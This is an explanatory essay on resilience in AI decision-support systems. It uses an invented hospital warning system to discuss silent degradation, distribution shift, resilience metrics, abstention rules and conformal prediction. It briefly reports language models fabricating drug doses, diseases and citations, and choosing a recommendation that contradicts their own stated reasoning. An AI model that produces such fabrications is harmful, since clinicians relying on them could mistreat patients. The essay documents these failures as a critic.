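# Resilience in AI decision-support systems: detecting bad predictions, falling back and recovering

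## How AI advice is produced and how it goes wrong

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use these systems to identify patients who may soon become seriously ill, and banks use them to judge who will repay a loan. The predictions come from a model, a mathematical function whose settings a computer has fitted to past cases. Every model is sometimes wrong, and one that worked well last year can be wrong far more often this year. A system is resilient if it keeps a needed function at an acceptable level through such a disturbance and restores it afterwards.

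The running example is an invented hospital whose warning system screens 1,000 patients a day. Of these, 50 will deteriorate, meaning they will become dangerously ill unless someone intervenes. The model's alarms catch 40 of the 50 while it is healthy, but only 20 once it has degraded. A simple rule that nurses can work out at the bedside, from readings such as pulse and breathing rate, catches 30. The healthy model, the degraded model and the rule all raise the same number of alarms, so they create the same work for staff and differ only in which patients they flag.

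| Method | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy model | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Bedside rule | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Degraded model | 20 | 30 | 40% |

These figures are roughly realistic. According to *Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System*, 3–9% of patients deteriorate at some point in a hospital stay, although the example counts only a single day. The healthy model's 80% is generous. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, a machine-learning warning score had a sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) of 51.8% at its moderate-risk setting. A bedside rule that performs better than a poor model but worse than a good one is also realistic. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 hospital encounters, using the chance that a score ranks a patient who deteriorates above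 one who does not. NEWS, a British bedside score, reached 0.829, compared with 0.895 for eCART and 0.808 for the Epic Deterioration Index, both AI scores.

### From data feed to outcome

Before a model can make a prediction, software has to gather the patient's data and convert it into the form the model needs. On a hospital ward, this data includes laboratory results and the pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate that nurses enter into the electronic record. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes a model that scored every adult inpatient every 15 minutes for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the record had no entry for oxygen delivery, the software filled in "room air". This is a sensible guess for most patients, but it hides a clear sign of trouble when a patient is on an oxygen mask and the entry is late. Missing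 values can also be much more common in use than in development. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* reports unexpectedly many of them when a Danish team connected an 84-variable leukaemia model to a hospital record system.

The model then turns the inputs into a number, and even with perfect inputs it may do this badly because it has learned the wrong pattern. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial product, reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that this figure fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill came from signs in the record that doctors were already suspicious, and a warning that depends on their suspicion is of little use to them.

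The model then produces a score, which people easily misread. The sepsis model's scores ran from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Somebody also has to choose the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm, and that choice trades off false alarms against missed cases. Raising eCARTv5's threshold from 93 to 97 increased the share of alarms that were correct from 9.0% to 14.2%, but reduced sensitivity from 51.8% to 38.6%.

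People must still be able to notice an alarm among everything else on the screen. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes how, after a software upgrade at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled up with reminders about mammograms and cholesterol tests. The hospital's system issued about 1.24 million alerts in total, when the researchers' statistical model predicted about 381,000, so a correct reminder would have been hard to find.

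The person then decides what to do. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, which the commentary on that model attributes to alert fatigue and workflow as much as to the model. The outcome, or label, comes last, and someone can check the prediction against it. It arrives late, and treatment makes it harder to interpret. If a nurse acts on a correct alarm and the patient stays well, the record can look the same as it would after a false alarm.

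With so many steps, a problem often shows up at a different step from the one where it began. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found none that covered monitoring of an entire working system, from data preparation to the application in which people use the output. Most of the effort goes into the middle steps, where the model produces its answers.

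### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers distinguish failures, errors and faults when they trace how a problem develops. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A *failure* is an event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause. Many errors never become failures, because the system does not use the wrong value or something overwrites it first.

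For the patient on the oxygen mask, the fault is the missing entry, together with a program that treats a blank as room air. The error is the wrong oxygen value and the low score that the model computes from it. The failure occurs when the score stays under the threshold and the ward gets no alarm. One component's failure is a fault for whatever depends on it, so the ward now has wrong information about the patient. A nurse who walks past and sees that the patient looks ill can still prevent the harm.

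Faults can also go unnoticed for a long time. The Boston hospital had an alert that reminded doctors to test the thyroid of anyone who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a year. The alert was a fixed rule and used no machine learning. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, and new patients did not qualify for a reminder until a year had passed, so the fault had no visible effect for the first year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly. One of the investigators discovered the problem by accident in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration. Wright and colleagues estimate that about 9,774 alerts had gone missing, though several of these can be for the same patient.

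Even a healthy model misses some patients. The invented hospital's model misses ten on an ordinary day, as its designers knew it would. Avižienis and colleagues use a second term, *dependability failure*, for when a system's service failures become more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. One missed patient is a service failure, while a fall from 40 patients caught to 20 is a dependability failure, provided that the hospital has said beforehand what it would accept. The two need different remedies, because checking a single doubtful prediction may do nothing about a model that has become worse overall.

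Flammini (2021), in *Digital twins as run-time predictive models for the resilience of cyber-physical systems*, applies the same vocabulary to digital twins. A digital twin is a computer model of a real object or process, such as a wind turbine or a production line, kept up to date with data from the real thing. People or software use the twin to predict what will happen and to guide action on the real thing.

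### What can disturb a prediction

The simplest disturbance is an outage, in the everyday sense that the system gives no answer. *P-WIN deployment* reports that requests for patient data occasionally failed during a 90-day trial of a warning model in a children's intensive care unit. Avižienis and colleagues define an outage more broadly, as any period of incorrect service, which includes a stream of wrong answers. Their definition has some merit, but most monitoring equipment is based on the everyday one.

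Missing or corrupted inputs are harder to spot because the system keeps producing advice. Another of the Boston alerts suggested aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients who were not taking one, and it relied on an outside service to identify the drugs in that class. After a server restart, a database problem made the service return no drugs for the class. The alert's rule was still sound, but without that data it fired for heart patients whether or not they already took such a drug. It fired 94,343 times in 19 days, compared with an expected 24,751.

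Sometimes every input is accurate and the world has changed. Statisticians call any difference between the data on which developers built a model and the data that it now meets a *distribution shift*. Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome. The joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) gives the chance of each outcome for a given input. In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same, whereas in *concept shift*, P(y | x) changes.

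Covariate shift does harm when more of the inputs are of a kind the model already handled badly. Suppose that the invented hospital's model catches 85% of deteriorating patients of the kind that filled its training data, and 35% of all others. On a day when 45 of the 50 are of the familiar kind, it catches about 38 of those and 2 of the others, for a total of 40. If a neighbouring hospital closes and the mix becomes 5 familiar patients and 45 unfamiliar ones, it catches about 4 and 16, for a total of 20, even though its catch rate for each kind of patient is unchanged. The performance of real scores also varies from place to place. In the comparison of early warning scores, the Epic index ranged from 0.727 on one hospital campus to 0.856 on another, although we cannot tell from those figures alone whether the patients differed or the relation between readings and outcome did.

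Concept shift would occur, for example, if doctors adopted a treatment that keeps patients with a fast pulse and low blood pressure from getting worse. These readings would be as common as before but would indicate less risk, and the model would keep raising alarms for them. A check on the inputs alone could find nothing unusual.

A supplier can cause a similar effect by changing the model, even when patients and readings stay the same. Many organisations rent a model over the internet and request it by name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users get and that the supplier does not publicly disclose. The change may be to the model's fitted numbers or to the parts around them, such as its standing instructions, safety filters or request routing. All nine suppliers in the paper's sample offered dated or numbered versions,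 but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently stood for. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) separates *version drift*, in which the supplier delivers the same model differently, from *product drift*, in which it replaces or removes the model behind the name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service from May 2024 while using it for several successive models. It recorded an upgrade in its changelog, so a careful customer could have known, but software that used the name would have kept running after the change.

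Even the supplier may struggle to see the effect of its own changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes from March and April 2026, mainly to the company's programming assistant: a lower default level of reasoning, a bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief. Users complained that answers had become worse. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problem. The update was only partly silent, because the company had explained the lower reasoning level to users in the product and the interface that other firms' software uses to call the model was unaffected.

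Language models can also generate text that is fluent but false. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) lists wrong drug doses, made-up diseases and citations to research that does not exist, and notes that models may be overconfident in wrong answers. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) tested for such errors by naming something that does not exist in 45 of their 100 orthodontic questions, so any substantive elaboration on it had to be unsupported. They also object to counting all fabrications alike, because a clinician acting on a fabricated treatment protocol is quite different from one relying on a fabricated reference.

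The reasoning in an answer can be right while the recommendation is wrong. Across nine leading models and 2,005 cancer-care decisions, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that in 3–9% of items a model stated the correct next step and then did not choose it. Stability is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. In an experiment with long conversations, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, an older, small model, fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in turns 81 to 100, while its stability score rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

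### Silent degradation

Most of these disturbances can make a system less accurate while it keeps running on time and producing output in the usual format. This is called *silent degradation*. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, considers it the most important difference between AI systems and the equipment that resilience rules were written for. His example is a bank's credit-scoring model. The bank gradually takes on a new group of customers who differ from those in the model's training data. The model still scores every application within its time limit, and every measure of availability stays normal, but its estimates of who will repay become less and less accurate. If the bank has defined failure as a certain number of hours offline, it records no failure.

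Engineers of distributed computer systems call a related problem *grey failure*, in which a component fails only partly. Shelby argues that AI makes grey failure the normal case. That may be too strong for the whole field, since he offers a constructed example and no count of incidents, but the Boston cases do suggest that quiet failures last longer than noisy ones. Users reported the flood of aspirin alerts almost immediately. But a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead stopped working for 850 days, while the reminders for children aged one, three and four kept working. The researchers found the fault only when they graphed all 201 active alerts and checked the graphs by eye. Of the 29 hospital information chiefs who answered their survey, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction of such a system, though the sample was not representative.

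The invented hospital would have even less evidence of a problem. Its degraded model raises as many alarms as the healthy one, so a graph of alarm counts would stay flat, and nurses used to false alarms might not notice a few more. If the model stopped working completely and the staff switched immediately to the bedside rule, they would catch 30 patients a day, ten fewer than usual. With the degraded model they catch only 20, so as long as it keeps running and nobody suspects it, the hospital misses ten more patients a day than it would with no model.

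## What resilience means and how it is measured

The number of patients the invented hospital misses after its model degrades depends on how soon somebody notices and what the staff do next. Most engineers would call this a question of resilience, but they disagree about what the word covers. The definition a hospital follows changes what it buys, practises and measures.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines resilience for AI systems. A system is resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in its environment or use, or if it can maintain its functions and structure through change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". The invented hospital's bedside rule would fit this definition because staff who switch to it know they are now catching 30 patients a day instead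 of 40, whereas an unnoticed drop to 20 would not fit. A few lines later, NIST describes resilience more narrowly, as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. The two definitions do not quite match, since a system that withstands a shock does not need to recover from it. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

Hollnagel (2009), in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*, offers a working definition of a resilient system as one that can adjust how it works before, during or after a disturbance, so that it continues to perform as required. He includes continuous stresses as well as sudden mishaps, which suits AI advice well because a hospital's patients can change slowly, with no obvious starting point. According to *System Resilience*, by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues, some practitioners count only how a system responds after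 a disturbance begins. A working group of the International Council on Systems Engineering takes the wider view and defines resilience as "the ability to provide required capability when facing adversity", whether by avoiding it, withstanding it or recovering from it.

### Woods's four concepts and the dispute over surprise

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who helped found the field of resilience engineering, thinks people use the word "resilience" for several different things. *Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015) sorts these uses into four groups. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the invented hospital.

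| Concept | Meaning | What would serve it in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returning to normal after a shock | A monitor (a component that watches for signs of trouble), a saved earlier version of the model, engineers who can repair it |
| Robustness | Absorbing disturbances, especially ones that somebody has modelled | Training data from varied patients, checks for missing readings, the bedside rule |
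| Graceful extensibility | Stretching when a surprise goes beyond the plans | Nurses with the time and authority to depart from procedure, help from other wards |
| Sustained adaptability | Staying able to adapt through repeated change | A long-term owner for the model, reviews of incidents, a budget for replacing the rule as well as the model |

The bedside rule could also go in the first row, since it keeps patients safer while the engineers work. Woods would put it under robustness because somebody planned it. In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), he describes reliability as a record of past performance and robustness as the ability to withstand known risks, if necessary in a "gracefully degrading mode". He reserves the term resilience for the ability to extend performance when nobody yet understands the challenge. So graceful degradation, which NIST counts as resilience,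 is only robustness for Woods.

The two usages conflict over redundancy, which means having more than one way to perform a function. Brtis and colleagues list it among the techniques for achieving resilience. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is closer to Woods, as it names redundancy as a way to achieve robustness. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026), a survey of AI that runs on local devices, takes a middle position in which fault tolerance deals with failure modes that designers have defined in advance, and resilience adds anticipation, adaptation and recovery under uncertain conditions.

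Woods has a good argument for being strict. Planners estimate how often each kind of failure will occur and prepare for the ones that seem likely or severe enough, but rare events are often more common than they estimate. He points out that Hurricane Harvey caused Houston's third "one-in-500-year" flood in three years. He worries even more about events that show the planners' whole picture is wrong. Before COVID-19, guidelines recommended an aggressive response to low blood oxygen. Doctors treating the new disease found that this could be excessive and worked out better care through informal networks that nobody had designed for the purpose. A backup model built on data from earlier patients would probably have repeated the old advice.

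Woods also argues in *Resilience is a Verb* (2018) that preparing for expected problems can make a system worse at handling surprises. He cites a finding by Carlson and Doyle that complex systems can be robust to the disturbances they were built for but fragile to others. Organisations that make their procedures faster and cheaper tend to remove the spare time and discretion that staff rely on in a surprise. When something then goes wrong, managers blame people for departing from the plan and enforce it more strictly.

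The distinction between robustness and extensibility is hard to apply to real equipment. Eisenberg, in *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, matches each concept to part of a power grid and classifies backup generators as extensibility, because they help in a blackout but are a poor long-term source of power. Yet anyone who buys a generator for blackouts has foreseen a blackout, so by Woods's account the generator provides robustness. Whether a device counts as extensibility seems to depend on what its buyers foresaw. Contracts and tests for coping with unimagined events are also hard to write, and Woods's evidence comes mostly from case studies.

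Ordinary preparation would help considerably with AI advice. The Boston hospital's alerts failed because of a changed drug code and a database fault, and people could have anticipated both. It therefore makes sense to use the broad meaning of resilience, in which a fallback (the simpler method that takes over from a withdrawn model) contributes to it. Woods's warning is still a reason to limit confidence in a fallback, because a bedside rule written for known illnesses may fail in the same epidemic that causes the model to fail.

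The concepts can also conflict. Eisenberg gives the example of a composite power pole, which survives storms better than a wooden one but costs more and is harder to replace. A hospital could face a similar choice between a complicated model that handles more kinds of patients and a simpler one that its own staff could repair in a day.

### Why availability is not enough

Engineers had ways to measure dependable service long before they debated resilience. *Availability*, a short NASA guide (Adams, 2016), defines *reliability* as the probability that an item performs its function without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. *Maintainability* is the probability that people restore a failed item within a given time. *Availability*, which combines the two, is the probability that a repairable item is working at a given moment.

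Over a long period, such an item alternates between running and being under repair. If it runs for an average time MTBF (mean time between failures) and each repair takes an average time MTTR (mean time to repair), the share of time for which it runs is the formula in Adams (2017), in *Formulas*:

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

A server that runs for an average of 718 hours before failing and takes 2 hours to repair has an availability of 718/720, or about 99.7%. Its owners can raise availability by making failures rarer or repairs quicker.

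As with the bank's credit-scoring model, silent degradation counts as running time here unless somebody has defined it as a failure. Even when somebody logs a fault, the usual definitions of availability leave out the time before anyone knew about the problem. The formula above gives what Adams calls *inherent* availability, which counts only unscheduled repairs as downtime. *Operational* availability also counts scheduled maintenance, waiting for parts and administrative delay.

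Most of an incident can pass before anyone investigates it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that, from August 5, 2025, sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts, which made some answers worse. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. An unrelated change on August 29 misrouted more traffic, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month, when more than half of the incident had passed. It deployed the routing fix on September 4, 30 days after the error began. The servers kept answering throughout, and the company's quality tests did not pick up the problems users were reporting.

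### The resilience curve

A resilience curve plots how well a system performs over time, so it can show partial failures that availability leaves out. The first step is to choose the *protected function*, the outcome that must survive the failure. For the invented hospital this is the number of deteriorating patients caught each day. Write q(t) for its level at time t and q₀ for its level before the disturbance. Normalised performance is then

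p(t) = q(t) / q₀

With a baseline of 40 patients a day, p is 1 for the healthy model, 30/40 = 0.75 for the bedside rule and 20/40 = 0.5 for the degraded model. The greatest drop is

D = 1 − (lowest value of p)

as long as performance falls below the baseline at some point, and zero otherwise. The average loss over a period of length T is

L = (1/T) ∫ [1 − p(t)]₊ dt

where the integral runs over the whole period and the small plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Without it, an unusually good week could cancel out a bad one. Preserved function is what remains:

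FR = 1 − L

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) uses these formulas to measure how well people perform when their AI advice gets worse. The idea comes from disaster research, where Bruneau and colleagues in 2003 measured a community's loss as the area between its performance curve and its pre-disaster level. Liu divides performance by the baseline and the area by the length of the period, which puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

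*Distribution Systems Hardening against Natural Disasters* (2017), a study of power networks, interprets the area as "aggregate harm". In the hospital, the area converts directly into the number of extra patients missed, which is q₀ × T × L.

Suppose that the model degrades at the start of a 30-day month. In the slow case, nobody notices for 20 days. Staff then use the bedside rule for the other 10 while engineers repair the model. In the fast case, somebody notices after 5 days, the repair again takes 10, and the healthy model runs for the last 15. For whole days, the integral is just a sum:

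Slow: L = (20 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.25) / 30 = 12.5 / 30 ≈ 0.42

Fast: L = (5 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.25 + 15 × 0) / 30 = 5 / 30 ≈ 0.17

| | Slow detection | Fast detection |
|---|---|---|
| Days degraded / on the rule / healthy | 20 / 10 / 0 | 5 / 10 / 15 |
| Greatest drop, D | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average loss, L | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Preserved function, FR | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Patients caught | 700 | 1,000 |
| Extra patients missed | 500 | 200 |

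The healthy model would have caught 1,200 patients in the month. Both cases have the same model, fallback and repair time, so the difference of 300 patients comes entirely from noticing the problem 15 days sooner. The largest drop in performance is the same in both cases.

Availability is also the same in both cases, which is perhaps the best argument against relying on it. The model runs for 20 days and is out of service for 10, so its availability is 67%. If the hospital had never noticed the problem and had left the degraded model running all month, availability would have been 100%, but 600 extra patients would have been missed. A manager with an availability target therefore has a reason to leave a bad model on.

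### What a single number leaves out

FR is a better guide than availability, but it can change considerably with the choices behind it, especially the choice of baseline. Preserved function is 0.78 in the slow case and 0.94 in the fast one when measured against the bedside rule's 30 patients a day, which is what the hospital could achieve without AI. It falls to 0.47 and 0.67 when measured against all 50 deteriorating patients, because the healthy model's ordinary misses then count as losses. The baseline also affected FR in real data from a chess experiment that Liu reanalysed, where FR rose from 0.385 to 0.443 when he took the baseline from all 20 earlier trials instead of the last 10.

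Because resilience is scored relative to a baseline, a mediocre system whose performance never changes gets a perfect score. A hospital that used only the bedside rule would have an FR of 1 and would catch 900 patients in the month. In the fast case, the hospital has an FR of 0.83 but catches 1,000 patients, so it was right to use the model even though the model failed. In the slow case, it catches 700 and would have been better off without the model. Liu recommends reporting performance under normal conditions alongside performance under stress, so that nobody can make a system look resilient by giving up the benefits of AI.

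The measurement period matters nearly as much. If the hospital measures the slow case over 60 days, with a healthy second month, FR rises from 0.58 to 0.79, although the same 500 patients have gone unnoticed. If it measures the fast case over only the first 15 days, FR falls to 0.67. A supplier who chose both periods could make the slower response look better.

An average also combines how far performance falls with how long it stays low. A month with 10 days on the degraded model, a failure that staff did not know about, and then 20 healthy days has an FR of 0.83. A month with 20 days on the bedside rule, a fallback working as planned, and then 10 healthy days has the same FR. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), which studies disruptions to metro services, sorts the usual measures into four families: magnitude, duration, area and rate. Reporting one measure from each family would distinguish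 the two months.

For anyone who must pick just one measure, Brtis and colleagues suggest a different one, the probability that the system delivers the *required* level of service, averaged over possible scenarios and weighted by how likely each is. An advantage is that the hospital has to state what it needs. If it requires 30 catches a day, it meets the requirement on 10 days in the slow case and 25 in the fast one. But if it requires 35, the figures drop to 0 and 15, and a day with 34 catches counts the same as a day with none. The averaging also needs a probability for every scenario, and Woods would object that nobody can assign one to a surprise.

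None of these totals shows who bears the loss. If the model degraded because the neighbouring hospital closed, about 29 of the 30 patients it misses each day are of the kind that was rare in its training data. The hospital could report an FR of 0.83 for the fast case even though nearly all the harm fell on patients from one part of town. A curve of patients caught also leaves out the time nurses spend working out the bedside rule by hand.

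Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Do we practice what we preach?*. Most of the 302 engineering definitions they examined describe resilience as a capacity that a system has even when nothing is wrong. But they find that researchers, including Bruneau and colleagues, often measure it with a single performance curve, which shows only how the system handled one event. If a flood never gets over the dikes, its curve contains no information about the pumps behind them. Similarly, the hospital's 30-day figures would provide little information about how it would cope with an epidemic or a corrupted data feed.

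Resilience can fall while performance stays level. Halekotte and colleagues give the example of a storm that destroys only a spare power line. Customers notice nothing, but the network is less able to survive the next storm. The same would happen at the hospital if the nurses who know the bedside rule left. The model would still catch 40 patients a day and FR would stay at 1, but the fallback would be gone. To detect this, the hospital would have to check directly whether staff can still use the rule, or collect curves from several kinds of disturbance.

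Even several curves cover only the disturbances that researchers thought to test. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) defines measures of rebound and graceful extensibility for AI agents that act through a body. The average recovery cost rose from 11.6 in undisturbed runs to 36.3 in runs with perturbations, and the agents' margin shrank as stress increased. These results are useful, but tests that use stresses chosen in advance measure what Woods calls robustness, even if the measures are named after rebound or graceful extensibility.

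Woods's *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016) proposes measuring how close a system is to *saturation*, the point at which current demands leave it unable to respond to anything more. This does not require predicting the next event. A ward whose nurses are already fully occupied might apply the bedside rule well enough on an ordinary day but have nobody free when several patients deteriorate at once.

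## Withholding a single unreliable prediction

Even in the fast case, the invented hospital's degraded model ran for five days before anybody noticed. Some bad predictions can be stopped sooner, because software can sometimes detect from one patient's data that a prediction is doubtful. *Abstention* means withholding the prediction for a single case and passing that case to a person or another method. It helps only if the withheld predictions are wrong more often than the rest, and if the person or method that takes the case does better than the model would have.

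### When a referral is worth its cost

Most systems decide by looking at the probability that the model attaches to its answer. This works only if the probability is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the outcome occurs. Among patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 20% risk, 20% deteriorate. In symbols, with p̂ for the stated risk and y = 1 for deterioration,

P(y = 1 | p̂ = r) = r

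for every risk r that the model gives. To check this, researchers group cases by stated probability and compare each group with what happened. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* reports an error of 0.039 for its model, with slight overestimation in the most confident group. That is an awkward place for it, since those are the answers that nobody would refer.

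A calibrated model can still be useless. If the invented hospital's model gave every patient a 5% risk, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 50 in 1,000 patients deteriorate, but its predictions would not distinguish the patients who deteriorate from those who don't.

Given calibrated probabilities, a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 says when to abstain. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer nothing and a referral d. If m is the probability of the most likely outcome, giving that outcome as the answer has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − m), and referring the case costs d. Referral is therefore cheaper when 1 − m > d, which is the same as

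m < 1 − d

With d = 0.2, the system should abstain whenever its top probability is below 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this rule does not need exact probabilities. Once the top probability is known to exceed 0.8, it doesn't matter whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

However, a hospital is unlikely to treat a missed patient and a false alarm as equal errors. Suppose that a miss costs 10, a false alarm 1 and a referral 0.2. For a patient with risk p, the expected cost is 10p without an alarm and 1 − p with one, so referral has the lowest expected cost when p is between 0.02 and 0.8. If a miss also cost 1, the range would be 0.2 to 0.8, and a patient with a 15% risk, three times the ward's average, would get no alarm instead of a referral. The cost of referral can also vary. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) defines it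 as a function of the case, so a hospital could set it higher at night, when one doctor covers several wards.

### Reading a risk-coverage curve

*Coverage* is the share of cases that the system answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if more confident answers are more often right, also lowers risk. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, use two hypothetical models to show why neither number is enough alone. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so a fair comparison needs equal coverage. Plotting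 risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, and a smaller area under it means better overall performance.

*A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* gives four points on such a curve for breast-cancer data. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers given, per 1,000 cases | Errors among the cases withheld at this step |
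|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.3% | 213 | – |
| 70% | 11.4% | 80 | 44% |
| 50% | 6.1% | 31 | 25% |
| 30% | 3.8% | 11 | 10% |

The last column shows when to stop withholding predictions. If a referral is a fifth as bad as an error, withholding is worthwhile when the model would get more than 20% of the cases wrong. That is true of the first 300 cases (44% wrong) and the next 200 (25%), but not of the 200 after that (10%).

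An overall error rate does not show which errors remain. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a system on images of the digestive tract whose resolution differed from that of the training images. Accuracy rose from 68% to 85% when the system answered only for the quarter of images it was most confident about. Most of the gain came from recognising healthy tissue. The system still missed 39% of the abnormal cases in that quarter, so a confident "normal" deserves less trust than the accuracy figure suggests.

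An automated second check can handle doubtful cases instead of a person. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes one for COMPOSER, a sepsis model in use at UC San Diego Health. A score above 0.75 triggers an alarm directly. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model extracts signs and symptoms from the clinical notes, and a separate calculation ranks the possible diagnoses. The alarm sounds only if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

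On past patients, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 72.1%. False alarms per correct alarm dropped from about 3.4 to 0.9. Results were similar for 754 later visits to two emergency departments. When the language model had to identify sepsis from the notes alone, its sensitivity was only 34.4%, so the gain came from combining two sources of information. The study did not test whether patients recovered more often.

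### Conformal prediction

Chow's rule relies on probabilities that may be badly calibrated. *Split conformal prediction* uses past cases to correct for this and gives a set of possible outcomes instead of just one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) is a textbook on the method. Suppose the hospital accepts a 10% error rate and has the records of 99 past patients, which the developers did not use to train the model.

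1. For each of the 99, take the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the model had thought the true outcome unlikely.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90. Suppose that this 90th smallest score is 0.3.
3. For a new patient, score each possible outcome in the same way and keep those that score 0.3 or less. These are the outcomes to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.7.
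4. If exactly one outcome is left, show it. Otherwise abstain.

For a patient with a 4% risk, the prediction set contains only "will stay well". For a patient with a 45% risk, neither outcome has a probability of at least 0.7, so the set is empty and the system abstains. If the 90th score had been 0.6, the minimum probability would have been 0.4 and the second patient's set would have contained both outcomes, which is no more helpful than an empty set.

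The method guarantees that the set contains the true outcome for 90% of new patients on average. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a short proof, which assumes that the 99 past patients and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that all orders of the hundred are equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The set contains the true outcome exactly when that place is one of the lowest 90, which has a probability of 90/100. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), a radiotherapy paper, states that for n past cases and an error target α, this probability lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if no scores tie. The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy, so a poor model also meets the guarantee, but its sets are less informative.

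Researchers use "coverage" for this figure as well as for the share of cases answered, but the two are unrelated. The figure is an average over many possible groups of 99 past patients. The true figure varies between groups with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so a hospital with an unlucky group could be getting 85%.

The guarantee also does not apply to the single answers that staff see. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients get a set containing both outcomes. Those sets are always right, so all 100 errors that the guarantee permits could fall among the other 500 patients, making one in five of the single answers wrong.

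A system can also meet its average target while failing completely for a small group. At the invented hospital, a system that predicted that every patient would stay well would be right for 950 in 1,000, which is above 90%, but it would miss all 50 who deteriorate. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows the same weakness in medical images, where the guarantee does not hold for each class separately. *Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Time Series* (2021) describes one remedy, which is to compute a separate threshold for each group defined by the inputs. A hospital can do the same for each outcome. With a 10% error target, each group needs at least nine past cases, and preferably many more, which is hard to achieve for rare illnesses. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) generalises the method by replacing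 the constant threshold with one that can vary with the inputs.

A distribution shift breaks the exchangeability assumption and can sharply reduce coverage. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney-disease models on a different patient population, where their prediction sets contained the truth only 22–25% of the time instead of the intended 90%. Two of the models still gave a single answer to almost everyone, so roughly three-quarters of those patients got a confident wrong answer. The paper suggests using such a drop in coverage as a warning sign, but it can be measured only once outcomes are known for many patients, which is too late to prevent the individual errors.

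### Unfamiliar patients

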